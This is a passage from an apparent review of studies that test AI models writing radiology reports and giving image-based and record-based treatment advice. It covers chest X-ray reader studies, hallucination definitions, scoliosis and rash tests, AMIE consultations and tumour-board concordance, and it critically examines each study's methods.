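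The radiologists' figure for enlarged hearts is probably a poor measure of how well they see them, because the software counts any unmentioned finding as a miss. A radiologist who writes five words for an emergency doctor may leave out a slightly enlarged heart because it does not explain the patient's fever. MedGemma's very long reports, by contrast, mentioned lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none, which would lead to unnecessary tests or antibiotics for many people.

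Results for rarer findings come from very few patients. Of nine pneumothoraces, the radiologists and AIRead each reported seven, MAIRA-2 five, MedVersa four, MedGemma two and Lingshu none. Neither the radiologists nor any model reported the miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through the lungs, often a sign of tuberculosis) that CT showed in ten patients. Such nodules can be invisible on an X-ray even though the patient is ill.

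Models also missed most nodules in a Swiss study. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (2026) describes a test of six models on 247 chest X-rays, again with CT as the reference. The most sensitive model found 27.3% of the nodules, almost the same share as MedGemma found in Seoul.

### Whether the Seoul comparison was fair

Trainees wrote 358 of the 478 hospital reports, but this does not explain AIRead's lead, because readers gave a 3b in 13.3% of ratings of trainees' reports and 15.8% of ratings of fully qualified radiologists' reports. The qualified radiologists may have been below their usual standard, though, because they were covering emergency shifts on top of their own work during a national strike by trainee doctors.

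The radiologists had two other advantages in the study. They had the patients' clinical information, while the models received only the X-ray. Some radiologists may also have seen the CT before completing the X-ray report.

The brevity of the hospital's reports is a stronger objection to the comparison. A radiologist might write "Right lower lobe pneumonia suspected" where a model writes "Right lower lobe pneumonia with small pleural effusion and cardiomegaly". An emergency doctor might treat the patient the same way after reading either report, but a reader who grades the reports against the X-ray can mark the radiologist's down for two omissions. AIRead's lead was largest in patients aged 65 or over, where its 3b rate was 5.7% and the radiologists' was 17.7%. In younger patients the rates were 4.8% and 9.3%. Brevity could explain this pattern, because older patients tend to have more abnormalities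 to mention, but the model could also be better at complicated X-rays.

Length also weakened the blinding, because readers could easily tell a 275-word report by MedGemma from a five-word one by a colleague. AIRead's reports were closest in length to the hospital's. Soombit.ai had trained AIRead on about 14 million X-rays and reports, many of them from 11 large Korean hospitals. The supplement does not name those hospitals, so it is unclear whether the one in the study was among them.

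The open models had a less favourable set-up. MAIRA-2 can use a side view, an earlier X-ray and the reason for the examination, but the researchers left these blank to keep the inputs equal. They gave the small version of MedGemma the prompt "Describe this X-ray" rather than requesting a report. Google has since released two newer versions of MedGemma. The study is therefore better evidence of how these models perform with little set-up than of how they could perform if a hospital put some work into them.

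The readers often disagreed about which reports contained a dangerous error. For AIRead's reports, their kappa on 3b scores was only 0.069, barely above chance. The published agreement rates limit what a majority vote could have shown. All three readers agreed on 86% of AIRead's reports, or 411, and split on the other 67. Each split report received at least one of the 76 ratings of 3b, which leaves nine ratings, so at most nine of AIRead's reports (1.9%) can have received a 3b from two or more readers. The same calculation for the radiologists' reports gives between 22 and 64 (4.6–13.4%). AIRead would therefore still have had fewer reports with dangerous errors under a majority vote, but dangerous errors that at least two readers agreed on were rarer than the headline rates suggest.

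At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, and the three readers were also authors. Blinding limits how much these ties could have influenced the scores, but not how much they could have influenced earlier decisions, such as which models, versions and prompts to test. Anyone can try AIRead on the company's website, so an independent group could repeat the comparison. The version in the study was for research only, and no regulator had cleared it for clinical use.

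### Earlier versions of the same model

Two studies from 2025 tested earlier models from the same company. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), four radiologists rated reports on 2,145 chest X-rays, which gave 8,580 ratings for each source. They counted a report as acceptable if they would have signed it unchanged. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 29.6% of those from GPT-4Vision, an early OpenAI model with image input.

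The raters also ranked the three reports on each X-ray and put the specialised model's first 60% of the time, even though they accepted slightly fewer of its reports than of the radiologists'. A top-ranked report can still be unsafe to use. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a report in which the model correctly identified a broken collarbone that the radiologist's report left out. The same report included a pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and mentioned a CT scan that the model had never received.

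The model's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 95.3% (181 of 190 cases). This is much higher than most results for general-purpose models, but the reference standard was radiologists' reading of the X-ray, so the 190 cases excluded any pneumothorax visible only on CT.

The systematic review by Huang and colleagues adds overall error rates for this study. Raters noted false findings in 11.3% of ratings of the model's reports and 9.7% of ratings of the radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. The review's summary table gives the model's count of false findings as 971, which is 11.3% of 8,580 ratings. Its main text instead gives 1,527, which is 17.8% of 8,580 and is also the review's count of the radiologists' missed findings.

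In the other study, Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital asked seven chest radiologists to judge reports from KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, Soombit.ai had trained the model on 8.8 million reports from 42 institutions. This appears to be the same collection that Hong and colleagues used. The model detected 81.2% of X-rays with an abnormality that needed attention, compared with 59.4% for radiologists' reports, but its specificity was lower (81% versus 93.6%). AIRead later showed the same pattern of higher sensitivity and lower specificity in Lim and colleagues' study. Most of the seven raters thought the model's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace those of radiologists.

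### The Healthcare AI Challenge

Harrison.Rad 1, a model from another company, was further behind the radiologists. It is the predecessor of the version described in earlier sections. At the ACR's 2025 annual meeting, the hospital group Mass General Brigham and the ACR invited radiologists to judge chest X-ray reports before learning whether a person or the model had written them. The participants found 65.4% of the model's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

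The organisers were independent of Harrison.ai and there were 113 raters, so the result does not depend on a few colleagues at one hospital. But the 2,840 ratings covered only 117 reports, an average of 24 ratings each. Extra ratings of the same report show how opinions differ, but they don't measure the model's performance on other X-rays. There were 117 cases according to the technical report and 117 reports according to the company's release on Business Wire, which suggests one report per X-ray. If so, the model and the radiologists reported on different patients, and part of the gap could come from one group having harder X-rays. The results were also preliminary, as AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* notes.

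The table compares the acceptance rates in these studies.

| Study | What counted as acceptable | Model's reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The rater would sign it unchanged | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | No revision | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Minor revision at most | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Healthcare AI Challenge | Clinically acceptable | 65.4% | 79.6% |
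| Lim and colleagues | No revision | 58.2% | 43.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Minor revision at most | 84.5% | 74.3% |

In Hwang's study, 66.8% of the reports by Soombit.ai's KARA-CXR needed no revision, compared with 75.7% of the radiologists' reports. In Lim's study, the shares were 58.2% for the company's AIRead and 43.5% for the radiologists. The patients and readers were different, so AIRead's lower share does not show that it is worse than KARA-CXR. But the radiologists' share fell much more than the models' did, which suggests that much of AIRead's lead came from an unusually low human baseline. Lim's study is also the only one in which a model did better than radiologists on acceptability.

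### Med-Gemini and Flamingo-CXR

Expert comparisons of generated reports began before multimodal large language models. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023) asked emergency physicians to rate reports on 500 chest X-rays. The physicians found an early model's reports about as accurate and well written as those of the hospital's radiologists, and better written than those of a remote reporting service. Emergency physicians act on such reports, but they are less likely than radiologists to notice a subtle omission.

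*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Google, May 2024) compares radiologists' ratings of reports by Med-Gemini with ratings of reports by Flamingo-CXR, an earlier Google system. The reports cover X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from IND1, a private collection from India. The table gives the share of cases in which raters judged the model's report at least as good as the original one.

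| X-rays | Med-Gemini | Flamingo-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, normal | 57% | 45% |
| MIMIC-CXR, abnormal | 43% | 42% |
| IND1, normal | 96% | 85% |
| IND1, abnormal | 65% | 53% |

A figure above 50% on this measure does not mean that the model won, because ties count in its favour. If t is the share of cases in which the two reports are equally good, and the model and the radiologist each win half of the rest, the expected result is

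t + (1 − t) ÷ 2 = (1 + t) ÷ 2

Two equally good writers would each score 50% if there were no ties, and 70% if 40% of cases were ties. Med-Gemini's 43% on abnormal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR is therefore below parity regardless of the number of ties, while its 65% on abnormal X-rays from IND1 could be above or below parity, depending on that number. On the abnormal MIMIC-CXR X-rays, it scored only one percentage point higher than Flamingo-CXR.

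Raters considered 72% of Med-Gemini's reports on MIMIC-CXR and 88% of those on IND1 clinically acceptable. These figures are hard to interpret without a matching rate for the original reports, because acceptance rates for radiologists' reports vary so much in the earlier table.

The published study of Flamingo-CXR, by Tanno and colleagues, counted favourable cases more generously. According to *ChestX-Transcribe*, the model's reports were equivalent or preferable in 56.1% of intensive care cases and 77.7% of cases from other inpatients and outpatients. Huang and colleagues report that a case counted if at least half of the raters took that view. With two raters, one favourable vote is enough, and raters who each favoured the model in a random half of cases would produce a result of 75%. This rule probably explains why Flamingo-CXR's 56.1% is higher than either of its results for MIMIC-CXR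 in Google's comparison. Both the model's reports and the clinicians' contained clinically significant errors.

### Much less evidence for CT and MRI

Med-Gemini's paper also includes one of the few expert ratings of CT reports written by a model. A radiologist judged 53% of the reports clinically acceptable. The test used 92 scans of the head or neck, all without contrast dye, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 63%. Google itself concluded that the reports did not yet match those of expert radiologists in quality. The result does not apply to abdominal scans, where a report has to cover many more organs.

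The rest of the evidence is thin. Of the 101 studies in the review by Huang and colleagues, 36 dealt with chest X-rays, 11 with CT (including angiography and combined PET/CT) and 10 with MRI. The review singles out 21 studies with results that a clinician could interpret. Only one of these had a model write reports from CT scans. The four MRI studies among the 21 tested impression writing or help with drafting and structuring reports, so none of them shows how well a model reads an MRI scan on its own.

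In the CT study in that group, which used 3D brain scans, experts could not tell 49 of 66 generated reports (74%) from human ones. This shows that the model had learned to write like a radiologist, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since a report can miss a haemorrhage and still sound human. CT models also did badly on the automatic scores in the previous section.

Reader studies of CT and MRI are scarce, partly because the reports take longer to check. A rater can check a chest X-ray report against one image, but an abdominal CT has hundreds. A hospital that wants a model to write CT or MRI reports cannot rely on AIRead's results and would need to run its own comparison on the kinds of scan it performs.

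### Why hallucination rates run from 0.3% to over 60%

AIRead's hallucination rate in Seoul was 0.3%, while the six models that Wang and Li tested in HalluCXR hallucinated in 61.9–82.3% of their outputs. Much of this gap comes from the studies' different definitions of hallucination. Lim and colleagues counted only content that a single frontal X-ray cannot support, such as a reference to an invented earlier scan, whereas Wang and Li counted any false finding or omission.

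The Seoul data show the effect of the definition. The second column below gives the published hallucination rates, and the third gives the share of reports that either described a lung opacity absent on CT or missed one that was present.

| Source | Hallucination by the Seoul definition | Wrong about lung opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 25.5% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 36.8% |
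| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 34.1% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 50.0% |

If any false or missing finding counts as a hallucination, at least a quarter of AIRead's reports contain one, and so do more than a quarter of the radiologists'. The true shares would be higher, because this column covers only one finding. HalluCXR checked 12, and a model with an independent 5% chance of error on each would make at least one error in 46% of its outputs (1 − 0.95¹²). Even after adjusting for the number of findings, the two studies are not directly comparable, because CT reveals more than the radiologists' reports that Wang and Li used as their reference.

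The requests also differed, as Lim and colleagues asked only for a report or description, while HalluCXR's headline rates also cover yes-or-no questions and differential diagnoses. The differential diagnoses almost always counted as hallucinated. In Seoul, radiologists identified hallucinations while looking at the X-ray, whereas HalluCXR used software to compare labels.

The remaining difference comes from the models. AIRead was built to write chest X-ray reports, and none of the six models in HalluCXR was. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* cites a 2026 reader study in which Harrison.Rad 1 had the lowest rate, 5.7%. MedRAX, another chest X-ray system, had the highest of the rates it lists, 53.8%, while MAIRA-2 had 19.3% and Gemini 2.5 had 10.8%. So rates can differ almost tenfold between models within one study. MAIRA-2's rate was close to its 17.4% in Seoul, which is some evidence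 that readers in different hospitals can recognise the same problem.

A vendor could therefore advertise a low hallucination rate for a model that never invents an earlier scan but often reports an effusion that is not there. Separate rates for false findings and omissions are more useful to a hospital.

### A review of 101 studies

The review by Huang and colleagues covers peer-reviewed studies published up to 15 May 2026. They rated the risk of bias, the chance that a study's design distorted its result, as moderate in 15 studies, high in 72, serious in 14 and low in none. Only five were prospective studies or tests in real clinical work, and only 36 reported results of direct clinical interest, such as acceptability, errors or time. Many of the others relied on the automatic scores discussed in the previous section.

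Of the 68 studies that the reviewers classed as technical validations, 61 had a high risk of bias because blinding was absent or unclear. All 68 had a high or serious risk because of how they handled failed reports. If a model produces no usable text for 10 of 100 X-rays and the researchers grade only the other 90, an acceptance rate of 80% means that only 72 of the 100 X-rays received an acceptable report.

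The reviewers planned to pool results statistically, but no two studies of the same outcome had compatible definitions, tasks and data. For example, the acceptance rates in this section measure different things. Raters in one study judged whether they would sign the report unchanged, another study allowed minor edits, and a third counted a case if half of the raters considered the model's report at least as good. An average of these rates would have no clear meaning. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptability, preference, safety and workload, which means that the studies can establish little about these outcomes, not that the models performed badly.

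The review has weaknesses. The reviewers assessed bias in the technical studies with their own checklist, which nobody has formally validated. For the 33 comparative studies they used an established tool, but they gave all 33 the same rating in four of its seven areas, which suggests rather coarse judgements. They also excluded preprints, where much of the work on recent models appears. The Seoul study came out in June 2026, after their search ended. It has the blinding and human comparison that most of the 101 studies lack, but it is retrospective, comes from a single hospital and did not track patient outcomes.

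## Treatment advice based on images

Patients and doctors can upload an image to a general-purpose model and ask what to do about it. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes patients who download their scans from a hospital app days before a follow-up appointment and, worried by the wait, ask a model to interpret them. The model has to read the image correctly and then choose a suitable treatment, and it can make a mistake at either step.

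### What a plan needs besides a finding

A treatment plan must account for the severity of the problem, the patient's other illnesses, current drugs and wishes, and what the guidelines recommend. For a long-term illness, the response to earlier treatment matters too. The system in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) therefore works across several visits and consults guidelines and drug formularies (official references on medicines and how to prescribe them). It is a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical consultations.

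*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee et al., 2026) includes one of AMIE's test cases in full. A 38-year-old woman has had a dull, burning ache in her upper abdomen for a week, and the likely diagnosis is gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining. She has taken ibuprofen, which can cause gastritis, almost every day for two weeks because of a painful knee. Under the reference plan, she stops the ibuprofen, switches to acetaminophen (paracetamol) for her knee, starts an acid-reducing drug, changes her diet and sees a doctor again in two to four weeks. She has no bleeding or weight loss, so she needs no urgent tests. She is afraid of cancer and asks whether she needs an endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach), so the doctor has to explain why not. An image of her stomach could show the inflammation, but the doctor can learn about the ibuprofen only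 by taking her history.

### How an error in reading the image reaches the plan

Suppose a model reads the image correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and 90% of its plans for those 80 are sound. That makes 72 sound plans based on a correct reading. The model misreads the other 20 images, but some of those patients may still get a suitable plan by luck. Suppose, as in the table, that half of the 20 do.

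| | Patients | Sound plan | Unsound plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the image correctly | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Model misreads the image | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 18 |

In general, if r is the share of images that the model reads correctly, s the share of plans that are sound after a correct reading, and l the share that are sound after a misreading, then

share of sound plans = r × s + (1 − r) × l

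In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A study that graded only the plans would report that 82% were sound, although 10 of every 82 sound plans followed a misread image.

A model that hasn't read an image correctly is still likely to recommend the right treatment when one treatment suits several diagnoses, or when the history points to the right treatment without the image. These lucky plans don't harm the patients who get them, but they make the model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a patient whose symptoms suggest a muscle strain but whose scan shows a fractured vertebra. The usual advice for a strain suits most people with those symptoms but could injure this patient.

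The gap between s and l measures how much the plans depend on reading the image. If both are 90%, the plans are just as good when the model misreads the image, so a high treatment score is not evidence that the model can read images.

### Back pain: good general advice, poor reading of scans

Zhang and colleagues put 25 general questions about the causes, treatment and self-management of low back pain to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts compared the 1,816 recommendations in the answers with clinical guidelines and judged 88.4% correct. The paid version of ChatGPT reached 99%.

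The researchers then gave the models five cases with images. In three of them, the models received only CT or MRI slices and had to write a radiology report. They scored an average of 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. In the other two, the models also received the patient's history and laboratory results, and had to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They scored an average of 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Since both scales start at 1, the first score is 23% of the way from worst to best and the second is 59%.

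Much of the improvement probably came from the text. One patient had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and the laboratory results included a positive test for HLA-B27, a gene variant common in people with the disease. Models typically named the disease but missed or misdiagnosed secondary conditions that could be found only in the images.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models based their diagnoses on the text rather than the images. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by repeating the two cases without the images. They also argue that the models' failure to earn full marks shows they could not read the scans. This overstates the evidence, because an answer with every diagnosis right still lost a point if any of its treatments went against the guidelines.

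The models also gave fewer disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, when they received images. They included one in 82.8% of answers to the general questions but in only 28% (14 of 50) of answers about images. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and the paid version of ChatGPT included none in the image cases.

The contrast between text and images is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose the five cases to be hard, and general questions about back pain are easier than a decision about one patient. Five cases are enough to show that these failures happen, but too few to show how often.

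### Scoliosis: errors at each step of planning an operation

Scoliosis is a sideways curve of the spine. In severe cases, surgeons straighten the spine with rods and fuse several vertebrae so that they heal into one solid piece of bone. To plan the operation from X-rays, a surgeon:

1. finds the most tilted vertebra at each end of the curve
2. measures the angle between these two vertebrae, called the Cobb angle
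3. classifies the curve by the Lenke system, which has six main types and extra codes for the lower back and the side view
4. chooses the fusion level, meaning the highest and lowest vertebrae to fuse.

*Reliability of Large Language Model-Based Artificial Intelligence in AIS Assessment* (Aktan, Koşar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on 125 patients aged 10 to 18 who later had this operation. Each model received the same front, side and bending X-rays as two experienced spine surgeons.

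In the first step, the models chose the wrong end vertebra 74–81% of the time, and about a third of all their choices were at least three vertebrae off. A correct angle requires both end vertebrae to be right. If errors at the two ends were independent, even the best model would have had both right in only about 7% of curves (0.264²). The researchers left the angles out of their statistical analysis because the models' choices were so inconsistent.

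The later steps went no better:

| Decision | Agreement between the two surgeons | Models' agreement with the surgeons' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Full Lenke class | 92.0% | 1.6–10.2% |
| Fusion level | 88.8% | 0.8–12.0% |

Aktan and colleagues required an exact match, so a plan one vertebra too long counted the same as one six too long. The models may therefore have come closer than these percentages suggest, but the surgeons agreed exactly with each other about nine times in ten. The models' accuracy averaged 17–20% across curve types, while guessing among six types would give 17%.

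A week later, the researchers submitted the same images with the same instructions. Agreement between each model's two sets of answers was no better than chance, so a family that asked twice could easily have received two different plans for the same child. A wrong plan can do lasting harm. Fusing too many vertebrae reduces the patient's movement and puts more strain on the rest of the spine, while fusing too few can let the curve extend beyond the fused section, which may require a second operation.

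Claude gave no usable answer for 17 of the classifications and 29 of the fusion levels, mostly because it declined to interpret medical images. Declining was the safest response any of the models gave. The others produced a full plan within a minute, compared with 11 to 12 minutes for a surgeon, but could word wrong answers confidently. In one published example, a model classified a curve mainly in the lower spine as type 1, which is a curve of the upper back, and explained the answer fluently.

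The paper reports values as low as −3.12 for Gwet's AC1, one of its supporting statistics, which cannot fall below −1. The raw percentages don't depend on this statistic. DeepSeek-R1 was released as a text-only model, so it may have received little from the X-rays beyond their printed labels, yet none of the other three models did significantly better. All four models are now old, and the researchers tried only one prompt. Results from Radiology's Last Exam show that newer models have improved quickly on difficult diagnoses, so the scoliosis test would be worth repeating.

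### Newer models on rashes, brain scans and mammograms

Models have done better with photographs of childhood rashes. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* (Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 on 15 real cases from a children's hospital in Istanbul. Each case included one or two photographs, a short history and basic laboratory results. The models had to give a diagnosis and alternatives, recommend immediate treatment and offer safety advice.

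GPT-5.1 named the right diagnosis in 9 cases, Gemini 3 in 12 and Grok 4.1 in 13. Three paediatricians rated each answer for usefulness and safety on a five-point scale, and 111 of their 135 ratings (82.2%) were in the top two categories. The 34 answers with the right diagnosis could have received at most 102 of those 111 ratings, so at least nine went to answers whose main diagnosis was wrong. Some of these answers may have recommended suitable treatment by chance, and others may have listed the right disease among the alternatives.

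The models failed on some serious diseases. All three missed variegate porphyria, an inherited disorder that makes skin blister in sunlight. The raters gave all three answers an average score of 2, meaning markedly incorrect or substantially incomplete advice. Gemini 3 also missed ecthyma gangrenosum, a dangerous bacterial infection that needs antibiotics quickly.

These results are promising, but they are weak evidence of how the models compare with doctors, because no doctors answered the same questions. The paediatricians who rated the answers had helped to care for the children and knew the diagnoses. Each model answered each case only once, so the ranking could change on a second run. The researchers dropped five cases, mainly for being too easy, which probably made the test harder than ordinary practice. They did not test the models without the photographs, so some correct answers may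 have come from the history alone.

GPT-5's results on scans are consistent with those of the back pain study. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang et al., 2026) found that GPT-5 averaged 95% on practice questions for the three American medical licensing exams, one of which concentrates on clinical decisions and treatment. On questions about brain tumours on MRI, it averaged only 44%, even though the researchers had selected slices through the centre of each tumour. If each treatment plan depended on one such answer, and 90% of the plans based on correct answers were sound, only about 40% of all plans would be both sound and based on a correct answer (0.44 × 0.9).

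GPT-5 answered 52–64% of questions about mammograms correctly, while specialised systems exceed 80%. Errors directly affect the care plan, because the main choice after a suspicious mammogram is between further imaging and a biopsy. A misreading can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or leave a cancer untreated.

### AMIE in text chats with images

Unlike the models above, AMIE can ask questions before it recommends anything. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg et al., 2025) describes a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash that requests images during a text chat. It first takes a history. If the patient mentions a rash, for example, it asks for a photograph and may request another angle or better light. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses and of facts it still needs. When it has enough information, it presents the diagnoses and a plan, then answers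 the patient's questions.

The study compared AMIE with 19 primary care physicians on 105 simulated cases. As in the practical exams that medical schools use, actors played patients according to a script. Each case included skin photographs, an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) or clinical documents such as laboratory reports. For each case, the same actor consulted both AMIE and a physician, in random order and without being told which was which, for a total of 210 consultations. Three specialists then rated each consultation and the written plan that followed it.

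The specialists rated AMIE's management plans as more appropriate than the physicians' for all three kinds of case, and they also preferred its interpretation of the images. Software checked whether each list of diagnoses included the right one. AMIE did better overall, but its lead was statistically significant only for the documents, which are mostly text. For skin photographs and ECGs, the difference could have been due to chance, partly because each group contained only about a third of the cases. AMIE's better plans may therefore be due as much to thorough questions and complete written answers as to better reading of images.

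Saab and colleagues also ran automated tests in which software played the patient and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the result. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 98% of the cases with documents but in only 28% of those with ECGs. AMIE ran on the same underlying model that graded it, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the specialists' ratings. They still suggest that AMIE was weak on ECGs.

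The comparison may also have disadvantaged the physicians, because they had to work by text chat. Doctors are more used to telephone and video consultations, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that earlier text-based studies may have underestimated physicians.

### AMIE by live video

The video version of AMIE uses newer Gemini models and divides the work among three components that run at the same time. The Talker speaks with the patient and uses only the last five seconds of video, so it can reply in about three seconds. The Perception Agent analyses longer stretches of video and records what it detects, such as a cough at the start of the call. The Planner updates the possible diagnoses, the treatment plan and the list of questions to ask.

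In the main study, actors played each of 100 cases with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text chat and with one of ten primary care physicians by video. Twenty other primary care physicians rated the consultations, using a separate 20-point checklist for each case. In the gastritis case, for example, the checklist gives one point for observing where the patient points when she describes the pain and one for stopping the ibuprofen.

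| Clinicians' ratings, main study | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Whole checklist | 83% | 75% | 68% |

AMIE by video scored significantly higher than the physicians on all four measures. On a separate yes-or-no question, raters considered the recommended treatment appropriate in 87% of AMIE's cases and 76% of the physicians'. This difference was not statistically significant.

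Without video, AMIE's perception score was 33 points lower but its treatment score only one point lower, so its plans depended very little on what it could see or hear. The gastritis checklist suggests why, because a doctor could earn all four of its treatment points without seeing the patient. Nagda and colleagues point out that they did not design the cases to be impossible to solve by text. The 79% is good evidence that AMIE can plan treatment from a conversation in cases like these, but weak evidence that it can do so from images.

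The perception score doesn't measure vision alone either. AMIE scored 41% by text, when it could not see the patient, presumably because it got some credit for asking the right questions. The physicians could see the patient and scored only six points more. They often relied on questions instead of asking patients to move a joint or press where it hurt, which AMIE did routinely. It is unclear how often these extra examinations would improve care.

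AMIE also missed things that a doctor might have noticed. One patient moved the left knee instead of the right during an examination, and AMIE did not correct the mistake. In some consultations, it did not tell the patient about warning signs. In separate automated tests on short video clips, it scored 3% on nystagmus (flickering eye movements), 24% on tremor and 29% on recognising a patient's mood. These signs can indicate neurological or psychiatric illness, so a treatment plan that relied on AMIE to detect them would be unreliable.

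Before the main study, the researchers ran a pilot with 20 other cases. Gemini 3 Flash, not clinicians, scored the pilot consultations.

| Automated scores, pilot | AMIE, video | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and examination | 70.4% | 55.0% |
| Treatment plan | 62.5% | 67.5% |

The physicians scored five points higher on treatment, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The pilot used different cases and a different kind of grader, so the higher treatment score in the main study does not show that AMIE's plans had improved.

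The main study also has weaknesses. The physicians had to turn their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face, and this may have made it harder for them to build rapport. The raters could hear AMIE's synthetic voice, so they could often tell which consultations it had conducted. AMIE produced its written plan after each call by combining several drafts, so the treatment score partly reflects this later work. Google, which developed AMIE, funded the study.

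### What simulated patients can and cannot show

Actors make it possible to compare the physician and the model fairly. Both deal with the same patient, experts have agreed on a good plan in advance, and a dangerous recommendation harms nobody. In real care, each patient usually follows one plan, so nobody finds out what would have happened with another.

The actors in the video study could wince or limp on request but could not produce jaundice or a swollen joint. The study also left out skin diseases, children and pregnancy, and had few older actors to play patients with several long-term illnesses. Those patients often take many drugs, which makes treatment harder to choose. The study therefore excluded many cases in which an image or the patient's other illnesses would decide the treatment.

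The earlier study with uploaded images used skin photographs and ECGs from real people, but clinicians wrote the histories afterwards to fit them. A history written by someone who knows the diagnosis may contain clearer clues than a patient would give. In written cases, such as those in the rash study, someone has also already selected the facts that matter, so the model does not have to identify them.

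No patients took the recommended treatments in these studies, so the studies cannot show whether a treatment would have worked, caused side effects or been acceptable to the patient. Google has tested a text-only version of AMIE with real clinic patients, as the next section explains. Real patients may also be less forthcoming than actors with a script. Nagda and colleagues cite a study in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot rather than a physician.

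## Treatment advice based on the written case record

In most studies of treatment advice, researchers give the model a written case summary that includes a radiologist's description of the images, even if the model could process the images itself. A good result therefore shows that the model can plan treatment from an expert's description, but not that it can interpret the images and plan treatment on its own.

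Treatment planning can go wrong even when the diagnosis is right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports and Recommending Treatment*, Sales, Gizaw and colleagues (2025) gave three older models the written MRI findings of 35 patients with vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. They replaced the tumour's name with "lesion" and left out the radiologist's conclusion. GPT-4, the best of the three, named the right tumour for 34 patients (97%) but chose the same treatment as the hospital's specialists for only 20 (57%). MRI findings contain little about a patient's general health or wishes, so some of the disagreement probably comes from missing information.

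### How a tumour board works and how researchers score a match

Most of these studies concern cancer, because hospitals record the decisions of tumour boards, which researchers can use as a reference standard. A tumour board is a regular meeting at which surgeons, medical oncologists, radiation oncologists and other specialists agree on a plan for each patient. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. A doctor condenses the patient's history, test results and earlier treatment into a summary, which can take from five minutes to more than an hour. The board discusses the case, often for five to twenty minutes, and the doctor then takes its recommendation to the patient.

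Researchers measure concordance by giving a model the same kind of summary without the board's decision, then comparing the model's plan with the board's. The result depends heavily on how exact the match must be. Yim and colleagues cite a study of 115 patients with gastrointestinal cancers in which ChatGPT-3.5 matched the board on the broad type of treatment in 83% of cases, but on the exact chemotherapy in only 65%.

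### Seventeen patients in Mainz

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested two models during the regular meetings of a head and neck cancer board in Mainz, Germany. They chose Gemma 3 (12B) and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss (20B) because both could run on an ordinary laptop inside the hospital. The board made its decision before seeing the models' advice, as the ethics committee required. The committee allowed the board to change its decision only if a model identified something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

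The table shows how often the models agreed with the board. Curative treatment aims to get rid of the cancer, while palliative treatment aims to slow it or relieve symptoms.

| Agreement with the board | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Curative or palliative intent | 16 of 17 (94%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Same first-line therapy, as the model's first choice | 6 of 17 (35%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Same first-line therapy anywhere in the answer | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

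The 94% is only slightly above the 88% that a model would have scored by always answering "curative", because the board chose curative treatment for 15 of the 17 patients. The gpt-oss model scored 59% because it gave no clear plan for seven patients, asking for more tests instead. It agreed with the board on the other ten.

In one case, the board improved its recommendation by adding an examination after Gemma 3's output included an incidental CT finding that nobody had followed up. The finding was already in the written record, and the choice of cancer treatment did not change. This suggests that the models were more useful for checking for oversights than for choosing a therapy.

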